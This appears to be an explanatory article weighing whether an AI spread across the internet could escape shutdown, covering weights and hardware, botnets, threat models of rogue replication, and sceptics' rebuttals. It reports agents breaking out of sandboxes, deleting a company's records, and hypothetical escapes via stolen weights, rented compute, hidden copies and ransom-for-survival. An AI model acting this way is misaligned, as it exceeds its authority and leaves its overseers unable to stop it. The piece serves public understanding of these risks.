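# Could an AI with internet access escape human control, and could society recover?

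## What it means for an AI to act through networked machines

In September 2026, The Indian Express reported, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the heads of OpenAI and xAI in calling for slower development of increasingly powerful AI systems. One fear behind such calls is that a capable AI could spread across the internet until nobody could shut it down. People disagree about whether that fear is justified, partly because they dispute facts about security and hardware, and partly because they use "escape" and "loss of control" to mean quite different events. This section therefore begins with what physically happens when an AI acts on a computer somewhere else.

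### Models, agents and the hardware they need

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer turns the text it has received into numbers, runs those through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and gets the next fragment of text. It then repeats the calculation for each fragment that follows. The computing power needed to produce answers is called inference compute, as distinct from the computing power used to train the model.

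On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when another program treats that text as instructions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, defines an agent in its preliminary report as a computer system that plans and acts by itself towards goals, using the tools it has. These tools may include a web browser, an email account or the ability to write and run code. Suppose a person asks an agent to find out why a website is slow. The model outputs a command, the other program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs the next command. This can go on for hundreds of rounds without anyone stepping in.

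When an AI agent logs into someone else's server and runs commands, its weights stay in the data centre where the model runs, usually one that its developer owns or rents. If the developer halts the computation, the agent can't send any more commands. Small programs that it left on the server may keep running, but without a model to direct them.

For the AI itself to move, someone or something has to copy its weights to another machine that can run them. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, and the machine must hold most of that in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. A typical laptop has about 16 gigabytes of memory. Engineers can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely (at half a byte each, the same model fills 50 gigabytes), though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. They can also split it across several machines, but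 the machines then lose time waiting for one another. Small models run on laptops and phones but are less capable. A home router or security camera can run a hacker's program but not a large model.

According to the UN panel's report, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. But running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than a cluster, so these figures don't show how many machines worldwide could host an escaped model.

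It also matters who already has the weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, so a copy running elsewhere would mean that somebody, or the agent itself, had stolen them. Developers of open-weight models publish theirs for anyone to download. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that these developers cannot later revoke access, monitor how people use the model or intervene when they misuse it. Nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model centrally, although whoever owns a machine can still shut down the copy running on it.

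### Worms and botnets

Programs that spread between computers are much older than AI agents. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one machine to another. It probes other addresses on the network for a weakness, such as an unrepaired flaw or a factory-set password. When it finds one, it uses the weakness to install and start a copy of itself, which then does the same. If each infected machine infects one more every hour, a single infection becomes 1,024 after ten hours, and growth slows only when vulnerable machines run out or their owners repair them. A botnet is a group of hijacked devices that someone else controls together. The devices typically get instructions from a server or from each other, and their operators use them to send spam or flood websites with traffic. Defenders can clean the devices one at a time or seize the controlling server, which leaves the devices infected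 but idle.

An AI could use this machinery in two ways. It could run in one place and direct small programs on many hijacked devices, as the operator of a botnet does. The small programs would spread easily, but defenders could disable the system by finding the machine that ran the model. Or the AI could place full copies of its weights on many machines. Defenders would then have no single centre to attack, but every new host would need the memory and processors described above. A mixture is also possible, with a few powerful machines running the model and thousands of weak ones handling simpler tasks. People who speak of an AI "spreading across the internet" seldom say which of these they mean, although each faces different obstacles.

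### Four types of rogue activity

"Rogue" here means only that an AI acted outside the scope its operators had authorised. According to The Indian Express, Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge University, objects that terms like "rogue" and "scheming" can bring in assumptions about intention that the AI's behaviour may not support. The narrow definition avoids this by making no claim about malice or consciousness.

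*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Oliver Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut worries that without these distinctions people will misunderstand each other, overreacting to some events and underreacting to others.

Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to a system, either by technical means or by tricking the people who run it. Sourbut treats this as a familiar problem. Cybercrime of all kinds costs trillions of dollars a year worldwide, but he considers it largely manageable because defenders find and repair weaknesses about as fast as attackers find them. The Hindustan Times reports that Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, broke into a real business during a hacking exercise that testers had mistakenly connected to the internet. The business had a name similar to that of the fictional target, and the model downloaded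 its user data and deleted records. Such break-ins can use simple methods. Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* describes agents as very good at finding login details that people have carelessly left exposed online.

Breaking out means that an agent escapes its sandbox, a test environment that should have no route to outside systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents left their sandbox in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, this was the only incident known in early August that involved breaking out; in the others, testers had given the models internet access by mistake or on purpose. Breaking out and breaking in can therefore occur separately, and a break-in alone is not evidence that a sandbox failed.

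A full escape would put the AI on machines that its developer does not control. An agent might copy its weights to a hacked company's server with suitable chips and start the copy there. If the developer then shut down the original, the copy would keep running.

In computer security, an insider is someone who already has legitimate access, so insider infiltration would not require an AI to break in or move to another machine. For instance, a company might assign an agent to maintain its servers, and the agent might use that access to create hidden accounts or weaken the monitoring of its own activity.

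Sourbut judged that breaking in and breaking out had both happened by October 2026, while full escape and insider infiltration remained "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". The categories are a little less distinct than the list suggests. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief on the Hugging Face incident, reports that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. A developer can stop an agent on its own machines only while the developer still controls them. People did stop the activity in this case, but owning the hardware did not completely guarantee control over it.

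### What counts as losing control

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release that accompanied the brief from the same UN panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, contains the most official definition of loss of control available. By this definition, people have lost control of an AI that acts autonomously when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. The panel had already said in its preliminary report of July that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that nobody can scientifically guarantee that agents will follow their instructions.

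Because the definition uses the word "or", read literally it covers a system that people can stop but cannot reliably constrain. The OpenAI agents arguably fit that description while they were outside their sandbox. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the term this broadly. In remarks that the Hindustan Times reported in November 2026, he said that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, and cited the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the term more narrowly. In an essay described by The Indian Express, they concede that agents had become better at exploiting weak environments and that companies had applied basic controls less well than they, Narayanan and Kapoor, had expected. But they argue that the agents were still working on their assigned tasks, that people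 could intervene, and that there was little sign the agents had lasting goals of their own. Russell and the two sceptics largely agree about what happened in July but disagree about how much has to go wrong before it counts as loss of control.

The panel does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it declines to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

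Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the phrase itself. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they accuse the panel of presenting a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and of neglecting ordinary corporate liability. The panel grants that the immediate lesson of the incident is that OpenAI and others overlooked basic security practice, but it is more concerned that training can produce unwanted goals. The criticism is persuasive about who should answer for the harm. It is less relevant to whether an AI could become impossible to shut down, because an agent that escapes a badly built sandbox is no easier to stop than one that escapes a good one.

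### Reach, persistence and damage

The fear of an unstoppable AI combines three claims: that an AI can get into machines nobody authorised it to use (reach), that it can stay on those machines or others like them while people try to remove it (persistence), and that it can do catastrophic damage from there. Public statements often don't separate these claims. For example, a commentator in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes future models that put their own survival first and might send themselves across the internet to computer networks around the world. Models that reached those networks would not necessarily be able to stay on them or do catastrophic damage from there.

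Agents have shown reach by breaking into real organisations several times, but this is weak evidence of persistence. An intruder needs only one weakness at one moment to get in, but to stay it has to survive changed passwords, repaired flaws and wiped disks. If the whole model is to stay, it also needs a steady supply of inference compute that the machine's owner does not notice or cannot withdraw. An agent whose weights never leave its developer's data centre can be very good at breaking into other people's systems without showing that it could run on them.

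Transformer notes that in every case it surveyed, the unwanted behaviour went undetected for at least several days, and in some cases for weeks or months. This is worrying because an intruder that goes unnoticed for weeks has time to prepare hiding places. But a long stay on a network that nobody was searching does not show whether the intruder could withstand removal once somebody searched. According to The Indian Express, a stronger claim would need evidence that agents have goals of their own, that they resist being shut down, or that they keep getting past the controls around them. The last two bear directly on persistence.

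An AI that persists on networked machines would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. A botnet can survive for years on badly secured cameras without threatening a hospital or a power station. The harm an entrenched AI could do would depend on which machines it held, what those machines controlled, and whether the people who relied on them could carry on by hand. An AI can also do damage without persisting. The Anthropic model in the mistaken test deleted a real company's records without having to establish itself anywhere, and an intruder's departure does not restore lost data.

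For the route that passes through all three stages, the logic can be written as a product of probabilities:

P(catastrophe by this route) = P(reach) × P(persistence, given reach) × P(catastrophic damage, given both)

To use invented numbers, if reach is certain and the other two factors each have a probability of 10%, the overall probability is 1%. If those two are each 50%, it is 25%. The break-ins of 2026 push the probability of reach close to 100%, but they are compatible with either result.

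An agent that is unusually good at breaking into machines is probably somewhat better at staying on them too, because an intruder can also use software flaws and stolen passwords to return after being removed. How much better depends on things that a break-in does not test, such as the supply of suitable hardware and how quickly defenders clean up.

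## The case that an AI spread across the internet could not be shut down

People who think an escaped AI could become impossible to stop usually imagine a sequence of events. The AI leaves its developer's machines, finds other hardware to run on, copies itself, avoids removal, gathers money or influence, and finally does serious harm. Some of these steps reinforce each other, because copies can earn money to rent more hardware, which can run more copies.

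METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, worked through such a sequence in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about, and researchers use it to decide what to test for. In METR's account, somebody steals, leaks or publishes a model's weights, and agents running on those weights earn money and spend it on processors to run more agents. METR estimated that if the agents captured 5% of the trade in business email fraud, where criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment, they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could then buy hardware through shell companies, or use ordinary gaming graphics cards. METR found no decisive barrier to the agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. It thought that shutting them down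 would be impractical if they spread across many hidden clusters of computers and used known methods of staying anonymous.

This was reasoning about the future, published well before the break-ins of 2026. At the time, METR gave the threat lower priority than more specific dangers, such as AI systems that speed up AI research. A large population of agents isn't a catastrophe in itself. To cause one, the agents would also need the ability to do something like disable a power grid or design a weapon, and evaluators can test a model for that ability directly, whether or not it has gone rogue.

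### What Amodei claimed

The idea reached a much wider public in September 2026 through *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei discussed the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task but did very little economic damage. He argued that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment (behaviour its developer did not intend) could have caused a catastrophe. Because AI was improving so quickly, he worried that such a swarm could, in "6–12 months", become capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He estimated the potential damage at "hundreds of billions of dollars" and expected this to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

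Amodei claimed less than many readers took from this. He wrote that a swarm might become able to do it, not that one would, and he did not say that any existing model could. A botnet that survived several weeks of cleaning would count as "persistent" even if it were eventually removed. Amodei also left open whether the AI itself would run on the hijacked devices. If it only directed them from its developer's data centre, the developer could still halt it. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would also be less than the trillions that, by Sourbut's figure, cybercrime of all kinds already costs each year. In a sequel published in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small", so his warning concerns what could happen if companies carry on as they are.

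The September essay offered few specifics about how a takeover would work, as Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. A post that Anthropic published in October appeared to be the first attempt to supply them, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). In that post, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe small models that spread over cheap connected devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. They call such an AI "challenging to shut down" because it would have no central point that anyone could switch off. The headline of Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) is a stronger claim than Zhou and Freeman made.

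### Leaving before anyone notices

The rest of the sequence depends on the AI first getting off the machines where its developer can halt it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this step in *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a smarter-than-human AI to conceal its plans until people can no longer respond, since revealing them early would invite shutdown. By the time its operators noticed the escape attempt, the AI might already be running in a rogue state's data centre, or have worked out how to run smaller, more efficient copies of itself on stolen computers.

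Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that companies would act on a warning. They say companies have fairly regularly seen AI models plan to steal their own weights, and have dismissed each case by saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived to count. If companies dismiss every failed attempt this way, only the model's lack of skill prevents a successful one.

The incidents of 2026 lend some support to the claim about late detection, since the companies involved took days, weeks or months to notice what their agents were doing. Stealing a model could take far less time. A model with 100 billion weights might fill 200 gigabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to copy out of a data centre at one gigabit per second. Limiting outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed would stretch the transfer to almost two days, giving a company that monitors its traffic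 a much better chance of noticing the theft.

The rest of the argument goes beyond anything that has happened. To escape fully in the way Yudkowsky and Soares describe, a model would have to form a lasting aim that required its survival, hide that aim through months of testing, get past the protections around its weights, and start a working copy somewhere else. An agent that breaks out of a badly built sandbox to get a better test score has done only a small part of this.

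Nobody has to steal an open-weight model. A person could download one, remove the restraints its developer trained into it, and release it onto the internet, deliberately or through carelessness. Criminals already choose such models for their lack of supervision. Sabin reported that, according to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, some malicious users had switched to open models after running into the safeguards on Claude, Anthropic's own model. The first step in the sequence is trivial for open models, so the remaining question is whether they are capable enough to manage the later ones.

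### Finding hardware and multiplying

An AI that escaped its developer's computers would need somewhere else to run. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, describes one way it could find a place in an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News. He imagines an AI that is willing to bend rules to accomplish its goals. It contacts a company that rents out computing power and arranges to run there. Either it pays the bill itself, or the people who pay don't know that it is there. Aguirre argues that nobody is then in a position to turn it off, because the developer no longer controls the hardware and the paying customer sees nothing wrong. The AI could then hack into more hardware or find money, for example in Bitcoin, to rent it.

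This version is attractive because it requires so little hacking. People rent processors over the internet every day, and rental companies do not inspect every program their customers run. But the rental company owns the hardware and can end the contract or shut off the machines as soon as it learns what it is hosting, so the AI is safe only while it stays unnoticed and its payments arouse no suspicion. The AI would also have to get its weights onto the rented machines, which raises the same difficulties as the previous step if its developer keeps the weights secret.

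The owners of the hijacked devices in Zhou and Freeman's scenario rarely look at them, and few would notice that their TV box was doing calculations for someone else. The AI would have to divide a model among several of these devices, and the model would run slowly. Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of days, far slower than a conventional worm. Their simplified tests do not show that small models can manage the whole process on real networks.

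Slow doubling can still produce large numbers. If N₀ devices are infected at the start and the doubling time is T, the number after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

With a doubling time of three days, 100 infected devices become about 100,000 after a month and about 100 million after two. This calculation assumes that nobody cleans any devices and that vulnerable ones never run out. There may also be fewer copies of the model than infected devices. If ten devices have to work together to run one copy, 100,000 devices can run 10,000 copies, each of them rather slow.

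Anthropic also suggested that such a botnet might later break into data centres and take over their powerful processors, which would speed up its growth. The Korea Times notes that the company's experiments did not demonstrate this. The gap is important because a botnet of TV boxes running small models would be a nuisance that is hard to remove, but the more alarming scenarios need a much more capable model, which needs better hardware than a TV box.

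Some outside experts find it believable that AI models could spread on their own. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI companies and governments, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have expected to be really worried by about the summer of 2027, a little later than Anthropic. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, also expects self-replicating models to appear, but calls it an open question whether they will have the form and consequences that Anthropic describes. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said nobody yet knows how likely autonomous spreading is. Geo News quoted her as saying "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

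### Surviving a search

Suppose that an AI has managed all of this and that governments and companies then set out to remove it. The case for its survival rests mainly on the difficulty of finding every copy. Part of this is simple arithmetic. If there are n hidden copies, and each has a probability p of escaping the search independently of the others, then

P(at least one survives) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

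If each of 500 copies has an independent 1% chance of surviving a search, the chance that at least one survives is over 99%, even though the searchers would find about 495. One survivor with a doubling time of three days could grow back to 500 copies in 27 days. On this reasoning, a search that removes 99% of an AI's copies would set the AI back about three weeks, unless the searchers also fixed the weaknesses it used to spread.

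The formula depends heavily on the assumption of independence, but copies of the same program usually behave alike. Once defenders can recognise one copy by its network traffic, they may be able to recognise all of them, which would make the chance of complete removal far higher than the formula implies. An AI could counter this by changing its code and behaviour from one machine to the next. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told reporters that he was troubled by the prospect of a worm that can improvise ways to hijack devices. Geo News also reports his view that such a system might be difficult to contain if it could spread without relying on a central service. Ordinary malware already disguises itself in simple ways, but a worm that kept reinventing its methods for months, as fast as defenders learned them, would be new.

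The hidden-copies argument also came up in a role-playing exercise in Washington, D.C., based on *AI 2027*, a fictional account of rapid AI progress. The participants included prominent AI thinkers and former government officials. When the AI in the game openly went rogue, the players agreed to an international shutdown and unplugged the servers. But they needed a few months to do it properly, and by then a highly intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find some way to expand again, by hacking, by manipulating people or by a method nobody had thought of. They had also switched off every other AI system that might have competed with it, so they counted the game as lost.

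An exercise like this is useful for exposing delays that people leave out of their plans. It cannot show what a superintelligent AI could do, because the participants have to decide that themselves. This one also assumes that a superintelligence could run on a few ordinary computers. The leading models of 2026 need far more computing power, and a version small enough for such machines would be less capable. Future models may well be more efficient, but the people searching for the hidden copy would presumably have more efficient models too, unless they had banned them.

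The AI also becomes harder to hide as it grows. A copy that does almost nothing is very hard to find, but it earns no money and causes no harm. Once it starts to work, its electricity use, traffic and payments can each give it away, and a larger population leaves more of these traces. Authorities might therefore fail to remove every copy and still keep the AI too small to compete with companies and governments that can use many more processors openly. The case for survival is stronger for a few quiet copies than for a large, active population, the kind that could do the most damage without extraordinary intelligence.

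### Gaining money and influence

An AI would need resources to grow from a few hidden copies into something dangerous. It could get money by emptying cryptocurrency accounts, locking companies' files and demanding ransoms, or doing remote work under a false name. It could then buy hardware and hire people, since people will carry out many tasks for pay without asking who the customer is.

The individual techniques are well established. According to Sabin, hackers have used AI agents to extort companies and to find previously unknown software flaws. Fraudsters were persuading office workers to transfer money to the wrong account long before they had AI to help. In these schemes, people chose the targets and spent the proceeds. An AI that ran the whole business for itself would have to open accounts, move money past bank and exchange checks, and keep paying for its hardware after the authorities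 froze some of its accounts. No system has publicly shown that it can do this for long.

### From network access to physical harm

Software could hurt people most directly by disrupting services that depend on networks. The article carried by Boston 25 News lists electrical grids, water and transport systems, and financial institutions as possible targets. It adds that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to repair weaknesses that a company like Google would fix quickly. An intruder could shut down the computers that such a service relies on. If it reached the controls and had detailed knowledge of the particular equipment, it could also give dangerous instructions to pumps or switches.

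An attacker wouldn't have to break into each service separately. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights, knocked out some financial companies and disrupted hospitals around the world. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect, and that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage. Attackers can also use weak devices. In 2016 criminals used Mirai, a botnet of everyday devices such as routers and cameras, to flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic. The attack also hit Dyn, a company that directs users' computers to the websites they want, and Amazon, PayPal and Twitter went offline for many people in the United States and parts of Europe, according to Engadget. These events are good evidence that a failure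 in one place can spread widely, but they were temporary, and causing mass deaths would take a much longer or more destructive attack.

In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote that his company's model Claude Mythos Preview had already revealed a potential to disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He believed that biological risks might soon follow and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind".

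An AI with money could also cause physical harm by paying people to act for it. It might order equipment from one supplier and materials from another, and hire a contractor who believed he was working for an ordinary company. It could also finance a group that already wanted to do harm. Aguirre points out that an AI might have no clear motive to attack a hospital, but people who want a ransom or a geopolitical advantage would, and it is easy to imagine them using AI systems to do it. Shutting down rogue copies would not prevent such an attack, because the AI involved would be obeying the attackers.

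The third route is persuasion. An AI that controlled email accounts could impersonate an engineer's manager and ask for a safety system to be switched off, or send false orders during a crisis. Everyday fraud shows that simple deceptions sometimes work. In more ambitious scenarios, the AI turns governments against each other or convinces people that it deserves protection. A plot that required hundreds of people to cooperate for months would give each of them a chance to become suspicious, and people who argue that an AI could manage this generally assume abilities well beyond those of present systems.

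An AI that controlled essential services might also use that control to avoid being shut down. Ransomware gangs already lock hospitals' files and demand money to release them. An AI could do the same but demand that people leave its copies running. The threat would be strongest if a hospital could not restore its systems from clean backups or treat its patients without those systems.

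## The case that the danger is overstated

Many computer scientists and security specialists doubt that an AI could escape and go on to cause a catastrophe, but they doubt different steps. Some think it could never reach enough machines. Others expect it to run short of chips or reveal itself. Another group accepts that AI agents can do harm but objects to how companies and journalists describe that harm. Few deny that agents can break into some systems, since agents did so several times in 2026.

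### Varied hardware and software

Vishal Misra, a computing and AI expert at Columbia University, argues in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet's variety protects it. Billions of devices connect through millions of routers, which come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems. A flaw in one make usually doesn't help an attacker break into another, so there is no single point from which to control them all. Misra adds that the internet is designed to survive the loss of any part, whether the attacker is a person or a model. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and expensive even for AI agents, and that it is more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

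If this argument is sound, an AI could not control every system at once, though it might still control a great many. The argument has less bearing on how long an AI could persist, because a network that routes traffic around failures does the same for an intruder's traffic, and a fix for one make of router does not fix the others.

The usual reply is that an adaptive attacker does not need one flaw that works everywhere. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, mainly at the University of Toronto, built a worm that uses a language model to devise a separate attack for each machine it meets. Defenders can halt a traditional worm by repairing the flaw it exploits, but this worm had no fixed method of attack, and it spread across an experimental network of Linux machines, Windows machines and small connected devices. The experiment shows that variety among machines need not stop a worm, but it does not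 show how often the worm would succeed against well-defended machines.

Some arithmetic shows what variety does for defenders. Suppose that each flaw opens a share s of all devices, and that the flaws are independent of each other. With n flaws, an attacker can reach

share reached = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If each flaw opens 2% of devices, 20 flaws open about 33% and 100 flaws open about 87%. Variety among devices therefore makes a takeover more expensive, by an amount that depends on the cost of finding each new flaw. That cost appears to be falling. After an attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets in October 2026, researchers at the security company Claroty developed working attacks on the same systems in 28 minutes, using about $6 worth of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. But these percentages assume that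 nobody repairs the flaws, and defenders have the same tools. Also in October 2026, Microsoft released its largest software update ever, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many of which people had apparently found with the help of Anthropic's Claude.

The internet is also less varied than a count of its routers suggests, because very different machines often run the same software. Among websites whose server-side programming language outsiders can identify, about 70% use PHP. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP announced two serious flaws, which several security researchers had learned to exploit with AI. The Center for AI Safety reports that fixes came out the next day, that many website owners took their sites offline as a precaution, and that the cloud company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. This case supports both sides, because one piece of shared software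 exposed tens of millions of sites, but researchers found the problem and fixes came quickly.

Differences between machines don't protect against attacks that trick their users. Emotet, a botnet that police took down in January 2021, infected 1.6 million systems without relying on software flaws to spread. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins explains in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that Emotet stole each victim's emails and contacts, then sent infected messages in the victim's name, sometimes as replies to real conversations. A language model could presumably write such replies more convincingly.

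### Scarce chips

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers a takeover unrealistic because the most capable models need huge data centres just to run. In the Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News, he said that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. The chips are in short supply and governments restrict their export. Thickstun told CBS News that an AI would need human help to get many more. Kevin Hamlen, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the University of Texas at Dallas, similarly thinks the danger will arrive only when criminals have dedicated computing resources for long enough.

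For the largest models, the numbers support Thickstun. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some leading models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, or weights. Even at half a byte each, 5 trillion parameters would fill 2.5 terabytes, the combined memory of more than 150 typical laptops. If chips remain this scarce, the leading models can persist outside data centres only in the few places with suitable hardware. This does not limit an agent's reach, because it can attack distant computers from inside a data centre.

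Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, calls computing power a "leash" that defenders have never had on a botnet. He told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices. A swarm of AI agents also needs a model. The provider of a commercial model can monitor the swarm and cut it off, while an attacker who uses an open model has to pay for computing power. An attacker might steal that computing power instead, as Guan and Blanchard's worm did by running open-weight models on the machines it had compromised.

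People who worry about self-replication also reply that small models are improving. Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, expect that by the end of 2026 small models will match GLM-5.2, which completed the replication sequence in simplified tests. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. The models that fit on cheap devices could not yet complete the process reliably. Thickstun's argument therefore describes the situation in late 2026 well, but it could weaken quite quickly.

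The danger could still be overstated even if small models learned to spread through a botnet the size of Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked TV boxes. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports Anthropic's estimate that such a network could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, but with no more combined computing power than about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors. A large AI data centre has tens of thousands of these chips. Scarce computing power would no longer prevent the models from persisting, but it would still limit damage that requires a lot of difficult reasoning. The models could still do damage that requires little reasoning, such as flooding websites with traffic.

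### Large files and heavy workloads

An AI may also be detected when it moves a model's weights. When the research group Palisade tested whether agents could copy a model from one machine to another, the file was about 119 gigabytes. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that replicating a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm. He did not consider replication feasible at present for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos, given the resources such a model needs.

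In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences by attacking them, compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He expects the results to look much less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring. But Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, concludes from the same experiments that a rogue AI may soon be able to copy itself to thousands of computers, after which nobody could shut it down.

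Hugging Face's response to the break-in of July 2026 gives O'Reilly some support. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the company detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. The agents had been active for about four days and left more than 17,000 log events. They had not tried to install a model on Hugging Face's machines, which would have given the defenders more to notice. The defenders were also hampered in reconstructing the attack. Leading commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so the defenders had to use a Chinese open-weight model.

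If large transfers and heavy computation attract attention, an AI cannot persist on monitored networks. But many networks, including most home networks, are unmonitored. The transfer may also be small, since a model with 9 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, fills only 4.5 gigabytes, about as much as a film. A worm might not even have to send the file. Zhou and Freeman note that it could download the weights from a public site, as ordinary users do every day.

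Some agents need to move very little data to copy themselves. *personality self replicators*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, considers agents built with a program called OpenClaw. Small text files of about 50 kilobytes define such an agent, while the model can run elsewhere. Copying the files to another machine would be enough to restart the agent there, if that machine had access to a model. This avoids suspicious transfers, but Lee's leash applies again if a company runs the model.

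Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, thinks Anthropic made its tests far too easy. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "Fear isn't evidence", he wrote, according to Nolan. The instruction to spread matters less than he suggests, because the researchers were testing whether a model could spread, not whether it would choose to, and a criminal could give the same instruction. The missing passwords were also partly realistic, since Centrum.cz reports that some of the TV boxes Kimwolf exploited left the factory with the same kind of entry point open. But Kurtzer is right that the tests fell well short of real household networks.

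### Autonomous attacks before AI

Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, denies that AI has made attacks autonomous or unusually fast. In MalwareTech he recalls that the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours in 1988. In 2003 the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". He expects attacks to keep improving as they have for decades, and he argues that defences can stop even the fastest ones without AI.

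This is persuasive against claims that defenders have never faced self-spreading attacks, but it does not rule out an attack that spreads widely, persists or does damage. Older worms did all three to some degree. Jack Nelson, security chief of the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". A slow worm that changes its methods may also be harder to remove than a fast one with fixed methods.

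Hutchins also says that anyone who connects a server to the internet will probably still see WannaCry infection attempts, nine years after its release. He had triggered a switch in the program that turned off the ransomware, but the worm kept spreading. WannaCry is an example of software that persists for years without continuing to do much harm.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Some critics accept that the incidents of 2026 were serious but reject the usual account of them. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls talk of agents going "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. He says the word obscures problems such as agents impersonating people, which he describes in two of the three incidents he discusses. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thinks the word shifts blame from a company that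 botched an experiment to the model, and makes the model seem almost alive.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, considers the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence. Misra agrees, and told the Associated Press that the sandboxes were extremely lax and that the agents communicated because their training had rewarded them for it. OpenAI had told the models to behave like hackers and had switched off safeguards that normally restrain them. According to a ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews, Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist whose team helped develop the test, said that its standard version restricts which outside services an agent can reach, but that companies may use their own setup instead.

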